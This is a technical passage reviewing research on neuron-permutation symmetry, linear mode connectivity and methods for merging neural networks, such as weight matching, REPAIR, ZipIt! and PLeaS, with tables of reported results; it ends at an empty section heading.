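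Testing the conjecture directly is difficult because there are so many possible neuron orderings. Even with one hidden layer, trying them all is practical only up to about 16 neurons. Entezari and colleagues therefore compared pairs of independently trained networks with pairs made by randomly reordering the neurons of one trained network. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers were similar in size for both kinds of pair and changed in the same way with width and depth. A search that tried random reorderings and kept the good ones also had similar success on both kinds. On VGG and ResNet networks, the search failed even on the reordered copies, for which a perfect reordering exists by construction. Its failure on independent networks is therefore not evidence against the conjecture.

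This similarity is not strong evidence for the conjecture either. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) point out in *Git Re-Basin* that we would see it even if independently trained networks still had barriers between them after the best possible reordering. The only way to settle the matter for a given pair is to find an ordering that removes the barrier.

### Two ways to match neurons

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed faster ways to find one. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike. For each layer, it runs the same training examples xᵢ through networks A and B and chooses the reordering P that minimizes

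Σᵢ ‖z_A(xᵢ) − P·z_B(xᵢ)‖²

where z_A(xᵢ) is the list of the layer's activations in network A. This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each worker one job when we know how well every worker does every job. Fast exact algorithms exist, and each layer is a separate problem.

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering π of all B's layers that brings its weights closest to A's:

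minimize ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖², which is the same as maximizing θ_A · π(θ_B)

The two are equivalent because reordering doesn't change the length of θ_B. In the example above, the dot product of the original's weights with the swapped copy's is −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. Swapping the copy's neurons back raises it to 4, so weight matching finds the right order.

With several hidden layers the problem becomes hard, because each weight matrix depends on the order of two layers at once. No fast exact algorithm is known, so Ainsworth and colleagues approximate:

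1. Start with network B's existing order.
2. Pick a layer, hold the order of the others fixed, and find the best order for that layer from both its incoming and its outgoing weights.
3. Go on to the other layers, and repeat until nothing changes.

Matching the neurons took three seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. The method has to compare outgoing weights as well because two neurons can have nearly identical incoming weights even when later layers use only one of them. If network A uses the first and B uses the second, a match based on incoming weights alone leaves them in place, and the averaged network produces half the correct output. The method also needs repeated passes. A merged ResNet-50 reached about 7% accuracy on ImageNet after one pass, compared with 51% when the method ran to the end.

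A third method learns the neuron order by lowering the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the lowest barriers but was far slower, and the gain over weight matching was fairly small.

### What matching achieved, and the role of width

All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to remove it between two ResNet-20 networks trained separately on CIFAR-10. They used weight matching, which removed the barrier only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67%. Averaging the matched weights produced a network that scored 51%, compared with about 76% for a single ResNet-50.

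Width may have this effect because a layer with more neurons offers more candidates for each match. The barrier may not fall steadily with width, though. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer mathematically and finds that the barrier left after matching falls, rises and then falls again as width grows.

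Matching can also merge more than two networks. Ainsworth and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST and aligned them all with one another. The averaged network had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals. Its accuracy was 98.3%, while each original reached at least 98.5%, so the lower loss came mostly from better-calibrated probabilities. But a reordering that works for one pair may not work for another. Sharma and colleagues note that the existing evidence concerns pairs. It does not show that each network has a single order that connects it to all the others at once, which merging a large group requires. In their experiments, barriers among three networks did shrink as width increased.

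Ainsworth and colleagues list several settings where their methods failed, including narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, and MNIST networks trained with too low a learning rate under SGD or too high a learning rate under Adam. These failures don't refute the conjecture, because the search may have missed a better ordering. For any network of realistic width, it is practically impossible to disprove the conjecture this way.

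### A counterexample

In very small networks we can check every ordering of the neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues built two such networks by hand for a task with two inputs, where the answer is "yes" if x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons. Network A tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and network B does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly. None of the four ways to reorder B's neurons connects it to A, because reordering moves neurons only within a layer and the two networks run the same tests in different layers.

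This shows that the conjecture depends on the training method as well as the architecture, but it doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only solutions that SGD is likely to reach. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example. In a small network with one hidden layer, AdamW and Muon, two optimizers popular for training language models, reach zero-loss solutions, and every path between them raises the loss. The conjecture applies only above some width, so this example doesn't refute it either.

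### Why activations shrink

Matching neurons alone worked poorly on standard deep networks. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) traced much of the remaining barrier to variance collapse, in which averaging networks reduces how much their activations vary across inputs.

Let X₁ and X₂ be the total input to a pair of matched neurons in the first layer of the two networks. At the midpoint, the averaged network's neuron receives (X₁ + X₂)/2. If X₁ and X₂ have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, then

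variance at the midpoint = ½(1 + ρ) × variance in the original networks

Two identical neurons have ρ = 1, so averaging them preserves all the variance. Matched neurons in real networks typically had a correlation of only about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. In the two-neuron example without matching, ρ is −1 and no variance is left.

The formula is exact only for the first layer, but later layers receive inputs that have already shrunk, so we should expect the shrinkage to build up. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. Jordan and colleagues found that the variance was almost zero by the end of a 35-layer fully connected network, and that it fell to less than a tenth in VGG and ResNet-50. A network can't distinguish between images if its last layers give nearly the same activations for all of them.

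### Restoring the mean and spread

REPAIR rescales the averaged network so that each neuron's activations have the mean and standard deviation they would have without the shrinkage. For a network at position α on the line, the targets are

mean(X_α) = α·mean(X₁) + (1 − α)·mean(X₂)

std(X_α) = α·std(X₁) + (1 − α)·std(X₂)

The procedure is:

1. Match the neurons of the two networks and average the weights.
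2. Measure the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's input in both original networks.
3. Run about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network and measure the same quantities there.
4. Rescale and shift each neuron's input to reach the targets, then build these changes into the weights and biases of the preceding layer.

If two neurons have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.4, their midpoint has √0.7, or about 84%, of that standard deviation, so step 4 multiplies by about 1.2. In convolutional networks, the method treats each channel as one neuron. The table gives the midpoint accuracy after matching, with and without the correction.

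| Networks | Dataset | Matching only | With REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original CIFAR-10 networks scored 95.5%, so the correction nearly closed the gap. On ImageNet a large barrier remained, about 20 points for ResNet-50 and 13 for the wider version. Without the correction, the average of two fully connected MNIST networks stayed above 90% accuracy only up to six layers. A simpler version of REPAIR extended this to 27 layers.

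Variance collapse also explains an apparent contradiction between earlier results. A strong matching method had reached only 77% accuracy at the midpoint between two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. In Git Re-Basin, Ainsworth and colleagues later reported no barrier between wide ResNets on the same dataset. Jordan and colleagues noticed that the Git Re-Basin networks used LayerNorm, while standard ResNets use BatchNorm. LayerNorm rescales the activations for each input, which can stop the shrinkage from building up. BatchNorm uses fixed scales after training, so the shrinkage persists. With ResNet-20 networks at eight times the usual width, the midpoint after matching scored 90.3% with LayerNorm and 32.3% with BatchNorm. REPAIR raised these scores to 93.2% and 94.4%.

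A corrected network is no longer an exact weighted average of the two originals, so it lies off the straight line between them. The results are therefore good evidence that matched networks can merge, but weaker evidence for the conjecture, which concerns the line. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ordinary-width networks seem to need a correction of this kind unless they use LayerNorm.

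### Why a shared pretrained start usually makes matching unnecessary

Every order of the neurons computes the same function, so the data can't determine which neuron learns which feature. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an ordinary layer the starting weights determine this. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights therefore begin with the same features in the same neurons. To swap two neurons, training would have to rebuild both of them. In the two-neuron example, the swapped copy is 2.8 away from the original, farther than the original is from all-zero weights. Fine-tuning rarely moves weights that far.

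There is also evidence that neuron order, once set, persists through training. Sharma and colleagues found that a single reordering can align two independently trained networks at each step of their training. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a study by Benzing and colleagues in which a reordering found at the end of training also connected the networks at their random starting weights.

This may be why aligning the neurons of fine-tuned BERT models didn't lower the barriers between them. Parts added during fine-tuning are an exception. The adapters in Qin and colleagues' T5 copies started from different random weights, so their neurons may have been in different orders, which could explain why those copies were not connected.

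A shared order is not enough to connect two networks, however, as the ResNet-20 copies that split at the start of training showed.

The architecture can also fix the order of the neurons. One way is to replace a layer's weights W with

F + D ⊙ W

where F and D are fixed numbers that every run shares, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and training changes only W. An entry of 0 in D freezes that weight at its value in F. Each neuron now has its own constraints, so separate runs might put the same feature in the same neuron and average well without matching. In practice this sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

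Bürgin and colleagues' explanation is that the inputs to a layer usually vary in only a few directions, so a neuron with some frozen weights can often get the missing information from other, correlated inputs. If one pixel is unavailable, its neighbours contain much the same information. All the neurons can still learn the same features, and because training tends to favour small weights, a consistent order emerges only if some features need much larger weights in some neurons than in others. The theory treats one layer at a time and assumes that its inputs lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

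### The extra symmetries of transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have more symmetries than neuron order. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head has four weight matrices. Queries and keys determine how much each word draws on every other word, and values and outputs determine what information it receives. We can change the weights in several ways without changing the function:

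- Reorder the heads of a layer, or the neurons of the feed-forward layers between attention layers.
- Multiply a head's query weights by any invertible matrix M and its key weights by the inverse transpose of M. Only their product matters, and M cancels from it.
- Multiply the value weights by an invertible matrix and undo it in the output weights.
- Rotate the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, and adjust every layer to match. This is exact once the normalization layers are in a suitable form.

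The way a model encodes word order can remove some of this freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares two common methods. Sinusoidal encoding adds a pattern to the input and leaves the symmetries of attention intact. Rotary encoding, which many recent language models use, puts a rotation between queries and keys that depends on the distance between two words. The matrix M then cancels only if applying it before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the free numbers in M from 4,096 to 64. In the paper's experiments, whether separately trained transformers connected after alignment depended heavily on the encoding.

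### Matching models with billions of weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used these symmetries to align pairs of separately trained public models. They begin with weight matching, which sets the order of heads and neurons, then learn the rotations and other matrices by gradient descent. At each step they pick a random point on the line between the models, measure its loss on training data and adjust the matrices to lower it. They adjust both models instead of holding one fixed, which adds no new possibilities in principle but made the search easier. On the language model Pythia-160M, this change lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18.

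The table lists the barriers in cross-entropy loss, measured on ImageNet for the image model ViT-L and on Wikipedia text for the language models. Numbers in the model names are approximate weight counts.

| Pair | No matching | Weight matching | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | not reported | 0.18 |
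| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 |

Weight matching, which had worked on wide ResNets, barely helped here even though it accounted for the extra symmetries. The attention symmetries mattered most in the image models. Leaving them out raised the barrier for ViT-B, the mid-sized image model, from 0.82 to 1.48. Size doesn't explain the remaining barriers, since Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B are about equally large. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training may all contribute.

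Even the low barriers need careful interpretation, because they compare the worst point on the line with the two original models, and the learned matrices also improved the points near the ends. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was about 13 for both originals, 9.7 and 9.8 a tenth of the way in from either end, and 15.7 in the middle. The loss in the middle is therefore about 0.48 above the two dips, but only 0.18 above the original models. The convexity gap of Juneja and colleagues detects this kind of hidden bump. The dips also suggest that the matrices had partly adapted the merged models to the Wikipedia text that Li and Shen used to learn the matrices.

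Results on other tests fit that interpretation. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B answered 83.9% correctly, and the average of the pair scored 35.5% without matching and 64.4% with it. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing gives 50%, the corresponding scores were 71.0%, 54.4% and 56.4%. Li and Shen expect that learning the matrices from more data would preserve more of these abilities, but they haven't tested this.

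## Networks with different starts and different tasks

Neuron matching can merge two networks that started from different random weights, provided both learned the same task. As the quadratic example showed, averaging two specialists for different tasks may produce weights that suit neither task, because each specialist's weights suit its own. Specialists that differ in both start and task have mismatched neurons as well as weights suited to different tasks.

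Researchers have mostly studied different starts and different tasks separately. Crisostomi's thesis, for example, has one part on networks with a common objective and different starts, and another on networks fine-tuned from one start for different tasks. *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (2025), a review of merging methods, describes neuron reordering as a way to merge networks trained on the same dataset. A few studies have applied it to networks trained on different data, from uneven samples of the same classes to classes with no overlap.

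### Uneven samples of the same classes

Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two parts. One had 20% of the images from classes 0 to 49 and 80% of those from classes 50 to 99, and the other had the rest. They trained a ResNet-20 on each part and merged the two networks with weight matching, which needs no data. They were thinking of organizations that hold separate datasets and can't pool them for legal or privacy reasons.

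On test images from all 100 classes, the merged network had a lower loss than either original and a much lower loss than the plain average, but it was no more accurate than the originals. An ensemble of the two networks and a single network trained on all the data both did better.

Loss and accuracy can move in opposite directions because confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 0.99 on one image and 0.01 on another. Its mean loss is 2.31 and its accuracy is 50%. If a merged network gives the right class 0.45 on both images and a wrong class 0.55, its mean loss is only 0.80, but its accuracy is 0%. A milder version of this probably happened with CIFAR-100. A network that saw few images of half the classes is likely to make confident mistakes on them, and averaging made the predictions less extreme. The merged network's probabilities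 matched its actual success rate far better than the originals' did. It was about as well calibrated as the ensemble and used half the memory and computation.

This experiment changed both the starting weights and the data, so it can't show how much each one reduced connectivity. Hepburn and colleagues' ResNets shared their starting weights but still lost their linear connection when trained on similarly lopsided halves of MNIST, so uneven data alone can break connectivity.

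Training a network on at least a few examples of every class may make it much easier to merge. Yamada and colleagues tested an older matching method, based on optimal transport, which can match one neuron to a blend of several. They trained network A on all the 4s in MNIST and 10% of the other digits, and network B on everything except the 4s. A merge weighted towards A scored 94.4% on all ten digits, close to A's own 95.3%. When A was trained only on 4s, the merged network scored 10.1%, although B alone scored 88.2%. This is an extreme case, since a network trained only on 4s can classify every training image correctly by always outputting "4", so its training does little to encourage useful features.

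### Rotating one network's digits

Yamada, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) varied the difference between two tasks in small steps in *Revisiting Permutation Symmetry for Merging Models between Different Datasets*. They trained one fully connected network on upright MNIST digits and another on digits rotated by a fixed angle. They then aligned the two networks with weight matching, averaged their weights, and tested the averaged network on an equal mixture of upright and rotated digits. The third column shows how well each original network did on the other's digits, averaged over the two.

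| Rotation | Distance between matched weights (× 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy on the other network's digits | Mixed loss of the average | Accuracy of the average on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.84 | 98.47% | 0.008 | 98.49% |
| 15° | 3.96 | 95.22% | 0.062 | 97.53% |
| 30° | 4.00 | 75.26% | 0.217 | 94.69% |
| 45° | 4.05 | 45.96% | 0.390 | 89.68% |
| 60° | 4.07 | 26.28% | 0.804 | 80.33% |
| 75° | 4.06 | 17.06% | 1.098 | 74.19% |
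| 90° | 4.03 | 14.79% | 1.280 | 70.86% |

In the first row, the control, both networks trained on upright digits and differed only in their random seeds, and matching merged them without losing accuracy. In the other rows, the networks still have different starts and only the angle changes, so the fall from 98.49% to 70.86% comes from the difference in tasks. The merged accuracy fell as each network did worse on the other's digits, which anyone can measure before merging.

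Even at 90 degrees there is no error barrier. Each specialist scores about 56% on the mixture of the two tasks, and their average scores higher. Matching has dealt with the different starts well enough to remove the barrier, but the average is still about 27 points worse than each specialist on that specialist's own digits.

### Why closer weights did not mean a lower loss

Weight matching minimizes the distance between the two networks' weights, but in the table that distance is a poor predictor of the averaged network's loss. From 60 to 90 degrees, the distance between the matched networks fell slightly, while the loss of their average rose from 0.804 to 1.280.

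Yamada and colleagues generated 30 different neuron orders for the 90-degree pair. The orders that brought the weights closer together did not give a lower test loss. A measure of sharpness based on the slope of each loss at its own specialist also predicted the test loss poorly. The slope is close to zero at a minimum, so it gives little information about the loss halfway to another network. Only the training loss of the averaged network on both datasets was a good predictor.

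Their explanation is that two networks trained on the same dataset can share a set of ideal weights, so bringing them closer moves both towards a point that solves the task. When the datasets differ, there may be no such point near either network. Reordering B's weights can bring them closer to A's, but they still solve only B's task.

Distance also doesn't account for curvature. Suppose the loss on each task has a curvature of 10 in weight x and 0.1 in weight y. One neuron order leaves the specialists 1 apart in x, and another leaves them 3 apart in y. By the ⅛ dᵀHd formula, their average has an excess loss of 1.25 on each task with the first order and 0.11 with the second. Weight matching would choose the first order because it puts the networks closer together.

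Even on a single task, networks don't have to be close in weight space to connect linearly. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) learned the neuron order by lowering the loss of the averaged network. The resulting loss barrier was relatively small, although the distance between the networks hardly changed.

### Choosing the neuron order with data

Yamada and colleagues therefore used that data-based method, one of the three that Ainsworth and colleagues had proposed. It works with a copy of network B's weights that can change freely:

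1. Find the true reordering of B that is closest to the free copy.
2. Average this reordering with network A.
3. Measure the loss of the average on images from both tasks.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the free copy, and repeat.

The result is always an exact reordering of B. The table gives accuracy on images from both tasks. In "Split CIFAR-10", one network learned classes 0 to 4 and the other learned classes 5 to 9. The small sample had 50 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 10 per class for the other datasets.

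| | Upright and rotated digits | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two specialists | 57.6% | 53.2% | 48.9% |
| Plain average | 56.1% | 45.8% | 10.0% |
| Weight matching, no data | 70.9% | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| Data-based matching, small sample | 88.8% | 77.8% | 82.6% |
| Data-based matching, all the data | 93.5% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| Ensemble | 84.5% | 75.9% | 79.8% |
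| One network trained on both | 98.2% | 94.0% | 95.6% |

On split CIFAR-10, matching neurons with data gave accuracy 31 points higher than weight matching. A suitable order of the neurons removed the barrier that ruined the plain average and avoided most of the excess over the specialists. Weight matching therefore does poorly largely because it picks a poor order, even though a good one exists. When the networks shared one dataset, however, Ainsworth and colleagues found that weight matching did almost as well as the data-based method.

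Most of the merged network's skill came from the specialists rather than from the 50 images per class used in the search. On split CIFAR-10, the merge reached 82.6% accuracy, while a network trained from scratch on those images reached only 38.5%. Choosing the images at random worked as well as more elaborate methods.

These results were obtained under favourable conditions. The CIFAR-10 networks were 16 times wider than an ordinary ResNet-20, because matching fails on narrower networks even when both are trained on the same dataset, and the merges used REPAIR to correct for shrinking activations. After aligning the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, Yamada and colleagues also tried the formula for the joint optimum, which weights each specialist by its curvature. It did worse than the plain average of the aligned networks, which they attributed to numerical instability in the flattest directions.

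### Specialists for disjoint classes

*ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* (Stoica, Bolya et al., 2023) drops the requirement that each neuron of one network pair with exactly one neuron of the other. The reason is that reordering the neurons of a network trained on task B does not change its performance on either task, so it stays bad at task A. Reordering can move its weights into a region that is good for task B and lies near the network trained on task A, but that region need not be good for task A.

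In their plot of the losses for two CIFAR-100 specialists, each specialist lies in a region of low loss for its own task only, and the networks on the line between A and the reordered B lie outside the low-loss regions of both tasks. They present this as a general problem with reordering, but Yamada and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on which order is chosen, since data-based matching found averages that did well on both halves of CIFAR-10.

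Stoica and colleagues blame the one-to-one pairing. If the networks solve different problems, some of A's neurons have no counterpart in B, and pairing them anyway mixes unrelated features. ZipIt! also allows pairs within a network:

1. List the neurons of both networks at a given layer, 2n in all.
2. Run a sample of unlabelled images through both networks and measure the correlation between every two neurons on the list.
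3. Take the most strongly correlated pair, average it into one neuron, and repeat with the remaining neurons until n are left.
4. Adjust the next layer so that each network's weights receive an approximation of their original inputs.

In a hypothetical case with two neurons per network, network A's neurons both output a signal s and network B's both output t. One-to-one matching must pair each of A's neurons with one of B's, so the merged layer outputs (s + t)/2 twice, and the next layer can't recover s or t. ZipIt! merges A's two neurons with each other and B's two with each other, so the merged layer keeps both signals.

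Real networks gain from this only if they contain near-duplicates. Stoica and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that merging adds for networks with one hidden layer. The bound is zero if at least half the features are redundant, because the useful parts of both networks then fit into one. With less redundancy, the bound shrinks with width as slowly as the one Entezari and colleagues proved, so it is of little use for networks of realistic size.

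### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The tests used networks trained on disjoint sets of classes, starting from different random weights. The CIFAR networks learned to match text descriptions of their classes, which put their outputs in a common space and avoided the problem of incompatible heads. The ImageNet networks each had outputs for all 1,000 classes but trained on only 200 of them. All the networks, including the originals, had their normalization statistics recomputed before testing. The table gives accuracy when the network must choose among the classes of both tasks.

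| | CIFAR-10, 5 + 5 classes | CIFAR-100, 50 + 50 classes | ImageNet, 200 + 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two specialists | 48.4% | 41.6% | 37.2% |
| Plain average | 43.0% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Weight matching | 46.2% | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| One-to-one matching by activations | 58.4% | 42.8% | 8.6% |
| ZipIt!, all layers | 79.1% | 54.9% | 8.6% |
| ZipIt!, early layers only | 83.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
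| Both networks run side by side | 87.4% | 73.5% | 63.3% |

On CIFAR-100, one-to-one matching removed the barrier but hardly improved on a single specialist. When the evaluation specified which half of the classes each image came from, the network merged by matching activations scored 61.0%, while each specialist scored about 83% on its own half. ZipIt! reached 68.0% with all layers merged.

Varying the networks' width helps separate the effect of different tasks from that of different starts. When two networks are trained on the same data, making them wider can remove the barrier that remains after matching. When they were trained on different halves of CIFAR-100, the accuracy of one-to-one matching levelled off at around 45% as width increased, while that of ZipIt! kept rising towards the 75% that the two networks reach together. A wider network has room for both sets of features, but one-to-one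 matching can't use the extra room. Consistent with this, ZipIt! worked best on CIFAR-100 when it could take more than 80% of its merged features from pairs within one network.

On ImageNet, allowing pairs within a network made no difference, which suggests that the specialists had little redundancy. With or without them, matching left a severe barrier, and the merged network reached 8.6% accuracy against 37.2% for one specialist. The different tasks explain only part of this barrier, because one of about 20 points remained between ordinary ResNet-50s trained on all of ImageNet, even after matching and REPAIR.

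### Leaving the later layers unmerged

The larger gains came from merging only part of the network. Later layers are usually more specific to a task, so partial zipping merges the early layers and keeps the later ones separate for each task. On CIFAR-100, merging 13 of the 20 layers instead of all 20 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 70.2%. The partially merged model needed a third more computation than one network, while running both networks takes twice as much.

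Partial merging saves less computation on harder tasks. On ImageNet, merging 22 of the 50 layers reached 55.8% accuracy with 1.55 times the computation of one network. Merging only ten layers reached 60.9%, close to the 63.3% of both networks together, but used about 90% of their combined computation.

Stoica and colleagues found the same pattern with four networks trained on separate datasets of dog breeds, cat and dog breeds, and two collections of birds. They merged every pair, using each task's original head. Plain averaging scored 11.3%, one-to-one matching 35.7% and ZipIt! 37.1%, compared with 75.5% for the separate networks. With only ten layers merged, ZipIt! reached 68.7%. When they merged all four networks at once, ZipIt! scored 16.8% with every layer merged and 65.3% with ten.

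A partly merged network has more weights than either original, so it isn't a point on the line between them. Its good performance is evidence that the specialists' early layers can be combined, but it isn't evidence that the specialists are linearly connected.

Yamada and colleagues later compared ZipIt! with data-based matching on the same pairs of networks. ZipIt! scored 72.1% on split CIFAR-10, against 89.8% for data-based matching, and 27.9% on split CIFAR-100, against 62.9%. Stoica and colleagues had reported 54.9% for ZipIt! on CIFAR-100, but their networks differed in width and training objective. ZipIt! uses images only to measure correlations and needs no labels, whereas data-based matching lowers a loss that requires labels.

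### Experts from two pretrained networks

Most specialists in use start from pretrained networks rather than random weights, and practitioners may want to merge specialists that started from different ones. Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, call this non-local merging, while local merging combines specialists from one pretrained network. They trained two VGG-16 networks separately on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies of them on up to 12 tasks, such as recognizing food, plant diseases, house numbers and satellite images. They took half of the specialists in each merge from each pretrained network.

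Their procedure relies on the finding that neuron order persists through training:

1. Use weight matching to align the second pretrained network with the first.
2. Reorder every expert that came from the second network in the same way.
3. Average the two aligned pretrained networks and treat the result as the common start.
4. Subtract this average from each expert to get its task vector, then merge with any ordinary method, such as task arithmetic or TIES-Merging.

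Alignment improved the result only moderately. The table compares merging networks trained from one start with merging networks trained from two, using the same architecture and tasks. Each figure is the merged network's accuracy as a percentage of the expert's, averaged over tasks. The "Corrected" rows add task-specific activation correction, the researchers' own method.

| | 4 tasks, one start | 4 tasks, two starts | 12 tasks, one start | 12 tasks, two starts |
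|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 43.4 | 54.4 | 29.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.0 | 45.8 | 55.4 | 30.2 |
| TIES-Merging | 76.5 | 9.7 | 61.3 | 8.1 |
| Plain average, corrected | 88.9 | 76.8 | 73.4 | 55.3 |
| Task arithmetic, corrected | 91.0 | 85.9 | 76.9 | 70.2 |
| TIES-Merging, corrected | 91.4 | 42.4 | 76.3 | 27.5 |

With four tasks and no correction, task arithmetic loses 27 points when the experts share a start, and this loss must come from merging different tasks. A second start adds another 27 points to the loss, even after alignment. With 12 tasks, the loss from merging is about 45 points, and the second start adds another 25. These figures probably understate the effect of different starts, because half of the experts in every two-start merge still share a pretrained network.

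The procedure suggests why TIES-Merging did so badly with two starts. Let D be the difference between the two aligned pretrained networks. Task vectors are measured from the average of the two, so those of experts from the first network contain ½D and those of experts from the second contain −½D. These parts cancel in a sum over equal numbers of each. TIES-Merging keeps only the changes that agree with the winning sign for each weight, so the D parts no longer cancel, and some weights would move towards one pretrained network and some towards the other.

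### Correcting activations for each task

Sharma and colleagues compared the activations of a four-task merged network with the expert's to find the cause of the remaining loss. The merged network's activations drifted further from the expert's with each layer, and their variance shrank compared with the expert's. Jordan and colleagues found the same variance collapse in merges of networks trained on the same task.

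REPAIR, with statistics measured on an equal mixture of images from all the tasks, helped with four tasks. It did badly as the number of tasks grew, and the variance of the activations became far too large. Training a new classifier on the merged features gave only a small gain, so the original heads were not the main problem either.

REPAIR gives each neuron one scale and one shift for all inputs. A neuron that responds strongly to satellite images in one expert and hardly at all to food in another has no single correct scale. Task-specific activation correction instead stores a scale and a shift for each neuron and each task, chosen so that on the data of task t

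mean(merged network) = mean(expert t) and variance(merged network) = variance(expert t)

In the table, this correction raises task arithmetic with two starts from 45.8% to 85.9% for four tasks. The gap between one start and two shrinks from 27 points to 5 for four tasks, and from 25 to 7 for 12 tasks. Much of the damage from different starts therefore came from the scale of the activations, which a simple adjustment can repair. The correction also added about 18 points for four tasks when the experts shared a start, so different tasks distort the activations even without a second start.

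The corrected network must be told which task each input belongs to, and it needs some data from each task to measure the statistics. The correction adds about 0.4% more weights for a ViT-B/16. The best results came from combining it with TALL-mask merging, which stores a mask for each task that selects which parts of the merged update to use. This kept 92.9% of the experts' accuracy with two starts and four tasks, and 88.2% with 12. Because each task uses a different set of weights, this result is weaker evidence that one set of weights can hold all the skills.

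A shared start did not guarantee a good merge either. Sharma and colleagues compared two ViT-B/16 networks, one pretrained on 1.2 million images and the other on 14 million. Merging 12 tasks with task arithmetic kept 89.4% of the fine-tuned experts' accuracy with the larger pretraining set but only 32.5% with the smaller one, about the same as VGG-16 kept when its experts came from two different starts. An error barrier separated the network pretrained on fewer images from its own experts, so fine-tuning had moved them out of the region linearly connected to it.

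Sharma and colleagues tried the method with only two networks pretrained on ImageNet, because nobody has established whether three or more can be aligned at once.

### The same tasks with one start and with two

Results from a later merging method, *PLeaS*, show the effect of the start even more clearly. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on four parts of DomainNet that share the same labels (clip art, infographics, paintings and photographs). They then merged pairs of these networks, some fine-tuned from the same pretrained network and others from two different ones. The table shows the average accuracy over the four parts.

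| | Two starts | One start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.5% | 53.3% |
| Weight matching (Git Re-Basin) | 17.8% | not reported |
| ZipIt! | 25.9% | not reported |
| PLeaS, same size as one network | 38.6% | 54.8% |
| Ensemble | 57.4% | 58.6% |

The plain average was about five points below the ensemble when the networks shared a start, and almost useless when they had different starts. For tasks this similar, nearly all the damage to the plain average came from the different starts, and no method that kept the network the same size repaired all of it.

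In the first of its two stages, PLeaS pairs neurons by their activations and merges only the most similar pairs in each layer, keeping the remaining neurons of both networks separate. A layer of d neurons with k merged pairs becomes 2d − k neurons wide, and the user sets the total size. PLeaS can merge a different amount in every layer, whereas ZipIt! merges whole layers up to a certain depth.

The second stage replaces the averaged weights. To see why this helps, take one layer with weights W_A and W_B and matched inputs z_A and z_B. Averaging both the weights and the inputs gives

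½(W_A + W_B) · ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

The last two terms pass one network's features through the other's weights, which neither network trained for. We want the average of the two outputs, ½(W_A z_A + W_B z_B). In each layer, PLeaS uses least squares to find the weights that best map the averaged inputs to the averaged outputs. Nasery and colleagues found that an older method, which fits weights by least squares without first matching neurons, reached only 12.1% on the two-start pairs, so both the matching and the fitting matter.

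They also merged the dog, pet and bird specialists from two starts, this time training a new classifier on the merged features. PLeaS scored 74.9%, weight matching 67.1% and the ensemble 82.9%. These scores are much higher than those Stoica and colleagues reported for merges with the original heads. A new classifier can use information that the old heads can't, but the two studies also used different networks.

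Making the merged network 20% larger than one original network greatly improved accuracy on DomainNet when the originals had different starting weights. When they shared starting weights, the extra size raised accuracy from 54.8% to 58.5%, almost matching the ensemble. But sharing starting weights didn't always make tasks easy to merge. In one test of image transformers fine-tuned from the same weights, the plain average scored 65.9% on one bird collection and 7.8% on another, and PLeaS raised the second score only to 8.3%.

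### How much data merging needs

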